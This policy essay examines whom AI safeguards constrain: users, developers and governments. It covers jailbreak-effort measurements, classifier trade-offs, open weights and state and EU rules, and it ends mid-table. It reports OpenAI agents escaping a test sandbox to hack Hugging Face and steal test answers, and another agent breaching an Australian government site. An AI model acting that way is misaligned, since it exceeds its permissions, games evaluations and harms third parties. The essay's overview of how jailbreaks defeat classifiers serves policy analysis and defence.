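Clymer and colleagues try to make the measured delay shorter than the delay a real novice would face, so that any error is on the safe side. The developer hires testers for their skill at evasion, pays them bonuses for success and excludes anyone who owns shares in the company. Testers may also attempt the easiest requests first, which a novice could not always do.

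Testing continues after release, and the developer promises to fix any serious weakness within a month. In one simulation, the risk crossed the limit three months after the sudden appearance of a technique that defeated all the safeguards. That delay depends on example settings and on a harm that takes novices a long time to bring about. The approach has trouble with harms that need only a few requests.

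Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model" and say that some of its assumptions are false. One is that the AI system affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, so the calculation leaves out novices who give up for fear of arrest. They argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none. That seems right, provided developers publish the estimates with the result, so that a sceptic can change the number of attempts and see how the result changes.

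The safety case also has a narrow scope. It relies on an expert judgement that the model adds serious risk only by helping novices, and it needs a red team more capable than the actors it stands in for. A developer would struggle to hire testers more capable than a major intelligence service. The paper's evidence that the safeguards will stay in place is the developer's own commitments and the judgement that no outsider is likely to be able and willing to remove them. The case offers no assurance against the developer's management, who could remove the safeguards themselves.

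The Knight First Amendment Institute essay objects more broadly that safety cases of this kind start from a model's capabilities and so favour remedies centred on the model, whereas good governance would start from the harm. The formula does leave room for other remedies, such as better-defended infrastructure, which would reduce the chance of success or the damage from each success. But a developer that uses the formula will naturally concentrate on the part it controls.

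### When a safeguard strengthens someone else

Taking a capability away from one actor can increase the relative power of those who keep it. For example, restricting access to the most capable models hinders small groups that can't train their own, but it also strengthens the companies that own the models and the governments they deal with.

Both effects were visible in June 2026, when Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that the model blocked some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and passed them to a different model. Members of a restricted programme could use Mythos 5 instead. Anthropic accepted that its blocks would stop some legitimate security work, and it was still designing a scheme to decide who would get the less restricted models.

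The best argument for restricting access to a model is that fewer users means fewer people who might misuse it. Suppose one person in a million would use a model to attempt a catastrophe. A thousand vetted users would probably include no such person, but a billion users would include about a thousand. Companies and states are few by comparison, and most of them answer to courts or voters at least some of the time. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which examines ways of giving cyber defenders better access than attackers, predicts that tight restrictions will reduce misuse significantly.

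Restricting access also leaves someone able to control how a system is used. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes offering the most capable systems only through hosted services or formal agreements, with identity checks, logs and the power to withdraw access, so that each use can be traced to an accountable party. A developer can relax a restriction that proves too strict, but nobody can recall weights after their release.

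Opponents of restriction worry about a different actor, the AI companies themselves. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes misuse seriously but objects that a few private companies increasingly decide who can work at the frontier and which research is permissible. Restriction does not constrain those companies, and it can shut out independent researchers who might have checked their work.

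Governments also gain from seeing models early. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a US executive order that provides for the government to preview certain models before any other trusted partner. The preview is nominally voluntary, and the threshold for it is classified. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, points to a motive for such a preview. An intelligence agency that holds secret software flaws would want to know which ones a new model can find, so it can exploit them before the victims install a fix. That gives the agency a reason to delay access for the people who would repair the flaws.

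Restricting access can also leave defenders worse off. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that independent researchers and small security firms may lose access while leading states and large companies pull further ahead. After the US government barred foreign users from Fable and Mythos, the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argued that such bans could drive other countries towards Chinese systems, and that restricting access does more harm than good in the long run. A restriction can also be hard to undo, because a company or agency with a long lead can use that lead to protect the arrangement that produced it.

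Restricting access to a model mostly delays harmful use, because other developers can later match its performance for less money. Bernardi and colleagues note that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. They want society to use the delay to adapt, by making harmful uses harder, limiting the initial harm and repairing the damage afterwards. For instance, a company worried about AI-written scam emails can train its staff to recognise them and limit how many people can open sensitive files. These measures protect against attackers using any model, including an unrestricted one.

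A short restriction on access seems easy to justify if it has a fixed end date and gives defenders early access. An indefinite restriction that a company or a security agency runs by itself is much harder to justify. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends that AI companies preserve access for allied security agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders when they close off general access. That would help those defenders, but the companies would still choose who counts as a defender. A proposal to restrict access should therefore list whoever controls access as a target actor and apply the five tests to them too.

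### Should a drafter assume the worst of everyone?

Applying these tests to a company or a ministry means supposing that it might misbehave. Hume defended this suspicion in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), endorsing the maxim that anyone designing a system of government should suppose every man "a knave" with no aim but his private interest. Alexander Hamilton later borrowed Hume's wording.

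Hume found it strange that a maxim treating everyone as a knave could be true in politics but "false in fact". He argued that honour restrains people less when they act in a group, because they can count on their own side's approval for whatever serves its interests. On this reasoning, the maxim fits a company or a ministry better than an individual researcher.

The economist Samuel Bowles has argued that rules designed for selfish people can make people behave worse. His 2008 paper, *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, describes six day-care centres in Haifa that began fining parents for collecting their children late. The share of late collections doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently come to see lateness as something they could buy.

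In a second experiment, villagers in rural Colombia who depended on forests for their living played a game in which each player chose how much to take from a shared resource. At first they took less than pure self-interest would suggest. The experimenters then let some groups talk among themselves, and those groups took even less. Other groups faced monitoring and a fine too small to make restraint profitable. These players held back for a couple of rounds, but by the end they were acting almost entirely out of self-interest.

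Economists call this effect crowding out. Bowles found it in most of the 41 experiments he reviewed. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) surveyed 50 experiments and again found that incentives weakened good motives more often than they strengthened them. They also cite the Boston Fire Department, which replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a 15-day limit and docked the pay of anyone who exceeded it. Firefighters claimed 6,432 sick days in the year before the change and 13,431 after it.

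The evidence on companies fits Hume's view better. Gray and Shimshack's review of research on pollution rules, *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (2011), found that monitoring and enforcement reduce both violations and emissions. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that an additional fine improved compliance substantially more than an additional inspection, and they detected no effect from non-monetary penalties.

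These findings are compatible because most of the crowding-out experiments tested individuals, often in anonymous games, while the pollution research covers firms that deal with real regulators. Neither set of studies directly covers AI developers or intelligence agencies. Still, it is reasonable to be strict with companies and more careful with individual employees, whose willingness to report mistakes is valuable and easy to lose.

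The Colombian game suggests that a token fine can be worse than none, because it weakens the sense of obligation without making compliance worthwhile. It also matters who imposes the penalty. Bowles reports that players responded well to punishment from peers who gained nothing by it, which is another reason to choose an operator with no stake in the outcome. He would extend Hume's maxim so that good policies use self-interest while also encouraging public spirit. His example is Ireland's small tax on plastic bags, after which use of the bags fell by 94 per cent and carrying one became embarrassing.

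*Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (Braithwaite, 2007) offers a compromise, a pyramid in which a regulator starts with persuasion and education and moves to harsher measures if those fail. Everyone knows that the harsher measures exist. This works for late paperwork or a poorly run safety team, but it is much riskier where the first violation could be catastrophic, since the regulator may never get a chance to escalate.

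### Which safeguards suit which actors

The table below applies the five tests to some common pairings. Its entries are judgements about typical cases, made on the assumption that each operator is competent. A know-your-customer check requires a provider to establish who a customer is before serving them.

| Actor | Misuse classifier on a hosted model | Know-your-customer check | Security for the weights | Outside audit backed by penalties | Contract limits on use |
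|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Strong, unless an open-weight model is good enough | Moderate; makes bans and police reports stick | Strong | Indirect; checks that the developer runs its filters | Weak; few people read the terms |
| Criminal group | Moderate; slows it down | Moderate; false identities cost money | Moderate to strong | Indirect | Weak |
| Foreign state agency | Weak | Weak; it can use front companies | Moderate at best | Indirect | Very weak; it has little to fear from a lawsuit |
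| Insider at the developer | Weak if staff can bypass it | None | Strong only if it covers staff | Moderate; can expose poor internal controls | Moderate; the insider can lose a job or face a lawsuit |
| Developer's management | None | None | None; management controls the weights | Strong if the auditor has full access and management can't dismiss it | Weak unless customers can detect a breach |
| Developer's own government, including its military | Weak; it may obtain a version without the classifier | None; its identity is already known | Weak if it can legally demand access | Weak unless the auditor is independent of the government | Uncertain; depends on whether the developer can see a breach and afford to object |
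| Reseller or cloud provider | Weak if it runs its own copy | Moderate; identifies the reseller but not its customers | Weak if it holds the weights | Moderate | Moderate to strong; the developer can end the supply |

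## Safeguards against users of AI models

Providers have the most control over users when they host the model themselves, because every request passes through their computers. They can refuse requests, close accounts, require proof of identity, and fix a weakness for all users at once. A ban achieves little if the user can open a new account in a minute, so bans need to be backed by identity checks, which are themselves of little use unless someone monitors what customers do afterwards.

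GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, describes how leading developers use this position. It covers misuse by non-state actors, mainly for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and describes five practices. Filtering the training data and further training afterwards change the model itself, while monitoring and access control apply to the service around it. The fifth practice, testing before release, helps the developer decide how to release the model and what protection it needs, but does not directly stop anyone from misusing it.

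### What each safeguard can stop

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This constrains novices, who depend on the model for knowledge they lack. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering withstood attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text. But the filtered model could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, so filtering is a weak defence against someone who already has the right documents.

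Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It stops users who ask outright and give up after a refusal, but not those who find a "jailbreak" (a way of asking that gets around the refusal) or who split a harmful project into questions that look harmless.

A misuse classifier adds a second barrier for the user to get past. It mainly hinders novices who need a lot of help, not skilled and patient attackers. It also covers only the misuse it is built to detect, so a classifier for biological weapons does not prevent fraud.

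Monitoring means looking for misuse after it has happened. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, explain in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024) that this is easier than judging each request as it arrives, because an analyst can consider hundreds of requests from one account together and may also have evidence of an actual attack. Monitoring constrains users who need the service for weeks or fear prosecution. It comes too late to stop a user who needs only one answer, and it can miss users who spread their requests over many accounts or hide behind a reseller.

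Tiered access gives different users different versions of a model. It keeps the least restricted version from people who cannot show a legitimate need for it, but an impostor with convincing documents or a dishonest employee of an approved customer may still gain access to it.

These safeguards also differ in how easily someone can change them. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could reuse alignment techniques, rates controls on a running service as easy to modify, requiring little computing power or expertise. Redoing the training data requires a lot of both. A provider can therefore quickly tighten a classifier after an attack, but it can also quickly remove the classifier or make it target political speech.

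### Anthropic's 2025 safeguards: a narrow target

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, although it had not yet determined that the model needed them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is fairly open about whom the Claude Opus 4 protections were meant to constrain, although the company kept its detailed threat models private.

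Anthropic aimed its safeguards at people or groups with a basic scientific background who wanted to make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It expected them to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrated on defending against "universal" jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, and especially against jailbreaks that anyone could find with an internet search.

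The safeguards left out a good deal:

- Harms unrelated to these weapons, such as fraud.
- Jailbreaks that work only on particular questions.
- Single facts that are already easy to find, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

Anthropic also claimed less protection against attackers who needed only a short exchange with the model, or who pursued a weapon by a route the company had not focused on. It required "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm but did not promise to block every path.

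Anthropic ran classifiers on requests and answers, followed by slower, more thorough checks, and hired contractors to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks. It also offered outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak.

The most informative test was a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and their average was 50. After passing seven questions, they each needed at least three more hours for the last one. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that produced nearly as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

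Both tests used earlier classifiers. The ones Anthropic put into service were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests, and the company warned that they might be less robust. In Anthropic's automated tests, the release version blocked 99.7 per cent of attempts to disguise 25 harmful biology questions using known jailbreaks, but this is little evidence of how well it would block new ones.

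Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks usually make a model's answers worse. In the public challenge, answers from successful jailbreaks scored lower for detail than an unrestricted model's answers on seven of the eight questions. But the company acknowledged that testers moved on once they reached the passing score, so the gap probably overstates how much jailbreaks degrade answers.

The threat model matters most in judging Anthropic's forecast that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or up to 73 days a year. This may be tolerable if a novice needs steady help for months as new problems arise in the laboratory. The forecast is much less reassuring if a novice could collect a complete plan in an afternoon and carry it out without further help. Anthropic considered this possibility and said it had no confident view of how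 likely it was.

The reward scheme gives a rough idea of what a private jailbreak might cost, since a skilled attacker who can earn $26,000 legally has little reason to sell for less. That price is close to the $30,000 limit that Clymer and colleagues set for a novice's resources, and a state agency could easily afford it. Anthropic thought black-market sales to its target actors were unlikely, because the jailbreak would have to stay secret from everyone hunting for the reward and because buying it would add to the buyer's risk of detection.

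### How much effort a bypass takes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that attacks companies' safeguards with the companies' cooperation, has published the best independent measurements of how well those safeguards work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 states that the institute's researchers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, although the time needed to find one had changed.

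| Test | Harmful subject | Expert effort |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, earlier system | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| UK AI Security Institute, system released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks* | Biological misuse | 5 hours |
| Davies | Other harmful content | 10 minutes |
| Anthropic, public challenge | Chemical weapons | 33 hours at least, 50 on average |

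The rows are not strictly comparable because the testers, questions and standards of success differed. The institute's figures come from specialists, and it expects a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack.

The institute reported that its jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Anthropic's claim that bypasses degrade the answers may therefore hold for typical attackers but not for the most skilled ones.

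Protection was also very uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and some answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack, and differences in general ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort a company puts into them.

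The hours of expert work that a jailbreak takes now may also be a poor guide to the effort required in the future. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation lets an attacker replace some skill and patience with computing power, at least until the provider detects the pattern.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

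On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is to last until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harmful use, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). Amodei argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

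Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safeguards, monitoring, security and alignment, and was moving more than 100 others. Rojas (2026) noted on 3 December, in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, that existing models remained available. In the first few days, the announcement therefore changed staffing and future plans more than what users could do.

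Withholding a new model constrains ordinary users more completely than any filter could. It even keeps the model from a foreign agency, unless the agency can steal it or recruit someone with access. But it does not constrain Anthropic's staff, and outsiders can still use the company's older models or those of its competitors. Anthropic also decides for itself when its filters are good enough.

### What changes when the weights are public

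Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls how others run the model. Users can switch off any classifier supplied with it, and the developer cannot fix other people's copies. According to Davies, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

The developer can't take the model back either once people have downloaded it. In a 2024 report, NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, gave the example of Mistral, a French company that released one of its models through BitTorrent. BitTorrent is a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it. Removing such a model from one website leaves all the downloaded copies in circulation.

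Open models also limit how long safeguards on closed models can restrict access to a capability. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A user whom every closed provider turns away may therefore need to wait only a few months for a comparable open model. The institute calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" when defenders use it to prepare.

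One safeguard for an open-weight model is to filter its training data before release. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute judged this kind of filtering effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but not necessarily durable once users train them further. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly concludes that filtering slows or deters adversaries without blocking them. If the missing data is public, a user can train the model on it, and general-purpose AI models now help with that work. Filtering may therefore become a weaker barrier for novices.

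Another option is to control what the attacker needs besides a model's help. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to obtain materials, grow cells without killing them or becoming infected, and find a way to spread the result. A supplier that screens its customers can interrupt this work whichever model the attacker used. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, treats measures across society as a necessary complement to technical safeguards. Such measures also protect against people who never use AI.

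Legal safeguards can apply to users and to the companies that serve them. Licences can forbid harmful uses, as Meta's does for its Llama models, but NTIA observes that such terms can be hard to enforce. The authorities can prosecute only users they can identify and reach. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This could restore some control over the use of large models, which tend to run in commercial data centres, but it would not reach someone running a small model at home.

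### The case for openness

People can run and modify open models without the developer's involvement, which makes the models useful as well as hard to police. A hospital or bank can use one without sending confidential data to the developer, and people can adapt one to a language or culture that the developer neglected. NTIA therefore argued for judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models, other technologies and open models already available. It added that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another.

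Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether an action is harmful usually depends on its context, which the model often lacks. For example, a phishing email may be an ordinary message about a deadline with a link in it. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker never gives the model. A model that refused to write any such email would also refuse a lot of legitimate work.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences should mostly be placed where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, for example, work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. If this is right, keeping weights closed provides less protection than it seems to, although they accept that being able to monitor users is a notable potential advantage of closed models. They also make exceptions for material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images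 of children.

The argument is strong for phishing and propaganda, but weaker where harmful requests are more distinctive. The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, so a blanket rule is unhelpful. Anthropic's experience supports this. Its classifiers made weapons advice harder to get by screening for a narrow class of requests, even though they could not identify who was asking.

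Some of the evidence has also changed since 2024, when Narayanan and Kapoor noted that information about making pathogens was readily available online and that the practical steps were the hard part. Those steps are still hard, but the UK AI Security Institute later found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. Models had also become better than human experts at advising on experiments that go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also judged that open models add little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but that was before models could complete a simulated cyberattack from start to finish. Marginal risk remains a sensible test, but assessments of it need regular updating.

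### Legitimate users and vetted access

Safeguards against rare attackers mostly affect other people. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of every million biology questions are dangerous, and that a classifier blocks 99 per cent of these and 1 per cent of the rest. For every million questions, it blocks 99 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly 99 per cent of the questions it blocks are harmless.

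Anthropic's tests show how a tighter filter can make this worse. After Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, the success rate of a later set of attacks fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent, but false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Anthropic thought that training on more examples of harmless biology would probably reduce the false alarms. Most people never ask about advanced biology, so these experimental rates don't represent ordinary use, but they suggest that customers who do ask about it would be the ones affected.

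Security researchers have the same problem, as Anthropic acknowledged when it released Fable 5. A defender looking for a flaw to fix may send exactly the same request as a criminal.

Vetted access supplies some of the context that the model lacks. Under the 2025 scheme, customers with a legitimate need could apply to use a model without the real-time classifiers. Anthropic's staff checked by hand whether the organisation was genuine and complied with company policy, and how well it protected its information. The company monitored these customers' use and searched black markets for their stolen access keys. Exemptions also give honest specialists less reason to look for jailbreaks, which might spread to people with worse intentions.

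Vetting is slow, though, and favours established institutions. A university laboratory can prove that it exists and show its security procedures, but an independent researcher may struggle to do either. Every exemption also creates an account that attackers have reason to steal. Anthropic considered it unlikely that an attacker would obtain or exploit an exemption, but its report describes no test of the vetting process comparable to the thousands of hours spent attacking the classifiers. A red team could apply under false identities, try to take over an approved account, and measure how long the provider took to notice.

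## Safeguards against the companies that develop AI

Developers run most of the safeguards against misuse by users and can switch them off, so these safeguards do little to constrain the developers themselves. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an OpenAI test that went badly wrong in July 2026. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to disable the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure how well its AI agents could carry them out. It put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. One of the models was more capable than any available to the public. No outside user was involved, so better filters on the public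 service would not have prevented the break-in.

### Four threat models for developers

"The developer" is too broad a label for a threat model because a company that overlooks a danger calls for a different safeguard from one that knowingly hides it.

| Developer | What it wants | Safeguard that fits | How the safeguard works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless firm | To be safe, but it lacks skill, attention or procedures | Standards | They set out what adequate care looks like |
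| Firm cutting corners under competition | To release before its rivals | Liability and penalties | They make the shortcut cost more than it gains |
| Firm that conceals what it knows | To keep bad news from regulators, customers or investors | Outside audit and whistleblower protection | They get information out by routes that management does not control |
| Leaders or staff who use the models to gain power | Control over rivals, the company or public life | Divided internal authority | Nobody can use the strongest models alone and unobserved |

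A firm can fit several of these descriptions. A careless firm may start hiding what it has done once it finds out. Outsiders often can't tell which description applies.

Carelessness seems to explain much of the Hugging Face breach. According to people familiar with the investigation, the agent hacked for days, and OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had ended and the FBI had learned of it (iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). Fines do little to prevent careless mistakes, but a standard can specify how isolated a test environment must be, who watches the agents and how quickly someone must be able to stop them. An inspector can check whether a company meets these requirements before an accident happens.

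A firm under competitive pressure may know the standard and skip it, because a month of extra testing gives a rival a month to release first. A penalty deters such a firm only if

p × F > G

where *p* is the chance that the authorities catch and punish the violation, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the firm gains from the shortcut. New York's RAISE Act allows civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day. Even the smallest of them takes in the maximum first penalty in about 18 hours. If the state caught one violation in four, the expected cost would be $250,000.

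Liability can cost a firm much more, because damages can grow with the harm. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face breach (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). But lawsuits come after the harm, and they deter only firms that think someone could prove what they did.

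A safeguard that relies on a threat is weak against a firm that controls the evidence. A report on frontier AI that California's governor commissioned cites the tobacco industry as a warning, because tobacco companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. The report concludes that transparency is insufficient without independent verification.

Outsiders can notice that a document is missing much more easily than they can tell whether a published one is true. In September 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If OpenAI had published a misleading assessment instead, the group would probably have needed inside information to spot it. An auditor with access to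 staff and records can look for such problems, and a whistleblower can tell the auditor where to look.

Company leaders, or a few employees with broad access, could also use the most capable models to gain power for themselves. They could have a model break into a competitor's systems, collect damaging material on regulators or run a covert political campaign. Fining the company may not deter someone who expects to control it or the people who impose the fines. Seizing power through the armed forces is a related danger, but it also involves the military's chain of command.

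Dividing authority within a company makes it harder for its leaders to misuse its models. The company can require two departments to approve any use of an unrestricted model, send the logs to a place where the chief executive can't delete them, and let the security team appeal to the board. This works only if the people who share authority are independent of one another. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation formally controls its for-profit company, but nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company. Those nine would have to restrain a company they help to run. The foundation added its second director without a company seat, Paul Christiano, in September 2026 to meet a condition of an agreement with California's attorney general.

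### What the current rules cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and places most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

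SB 53 works best on a firm that is honest but may be careless, since it requires the firm to write down its precautions and follow them. It sets no standard for how good those precautions must be. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could publish a framework that commits it to essentially nothing, or drop a commitment by publishing a new version. A firm that assesses nothing also has nothing to summarise, and Arnold and Llerena warn that such reporting duties can reward companies for assessing less unless the law sets a minimum.

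The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, but it provides no systematic way to find false statements. ARI expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have required annual outside audits, after a delay to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties.

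Exposing concealment therefore depends largely on whistleblowers. SB 53 protects "covered employees" who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53 itself. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but that law protects reports of legal violations, and a dangerous practice may be legal. The public also cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), the reports go to legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed.

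SB 53 also largely fails to cover leaders who misuse a model. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evade its developer's or user's control, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". A chief executive who personally directed a cyberattack on a competitor would be supervising the model, so the attack would probably fall outside the definition however much damage it did.

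New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of California's definitions, including this one. It gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can fill some gaps by writing further reporting rules without waiting for the legislature. SB 53 grants no similar power, because its drafters removed a provision that would have let the attorney general revise key definitions (Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*). New York's legislators also dropped a requirement for outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

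The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), which should make it easier for an honest firm to come forward. The AI Office can also demand documents and evaluate models itself. OpenAI told it about the Hugging Face breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act did require a report in that case but may not in future ones. The Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, so an incident involving only an unreleased model may be harder to bring under it. (A code of practice, with a clause on security, spells out how providers can comply.)

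The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord goes further on audits than either state law, but the companies hire the auditors themselves, and the auditors may start a month before the standards exist.

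| Instrument | Developer it suits | What it covers before public release | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Honest but possibly careless | Summaries of internal risk assessments; incidents that meet a high threshold | Attorney general, helped by whistleblowers; the emergency office reviews reports |
| RAISE Act | Honest but possibly careless, and slow to report | Much the same as SB 53, with faster reports | Attorney general and a dedicated office that can write rules |
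| EU duties | Careless; some reach against concealment | Serious incidents, though coverage of unreleased models is uncertain | AI Office |
| White House accord | Willing to cooperate | Internal controls, once the standards exist | Auditors whom the companies hire |

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government site. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

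The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Early on 19 June, it hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to the agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or other personal information.

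OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia's inbox for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

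Probably none of the four instruments required OpenAI to tell Australia. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require death, injury or a catastrophe that has occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This agent attacked Services Australia, and the published timeline mentions no deception of OpenAI. California had already said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Even if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had until about 27 August to report to California's emergency office, and would not have had to notify Canberra.

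The RAISE Act has almost the same list of incidents and was not yet in force. The companies had not yet signed the accord. The EU duty might have applied if the breach counted as a serious incident, but the report would have gone to the AI Office. Australian law also offered little help. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that, according to the agency's own plans, it had no legal authority to make third parties share information about breaches affecting credentials it had issued. The federal auditor had recommended a new power for incidents involving Medicare or Centrelink identifiers, but OpenAI said this breach exposed none.

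A stricter reporting deadline would also have removed only part of the delay:

| Period | Length | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
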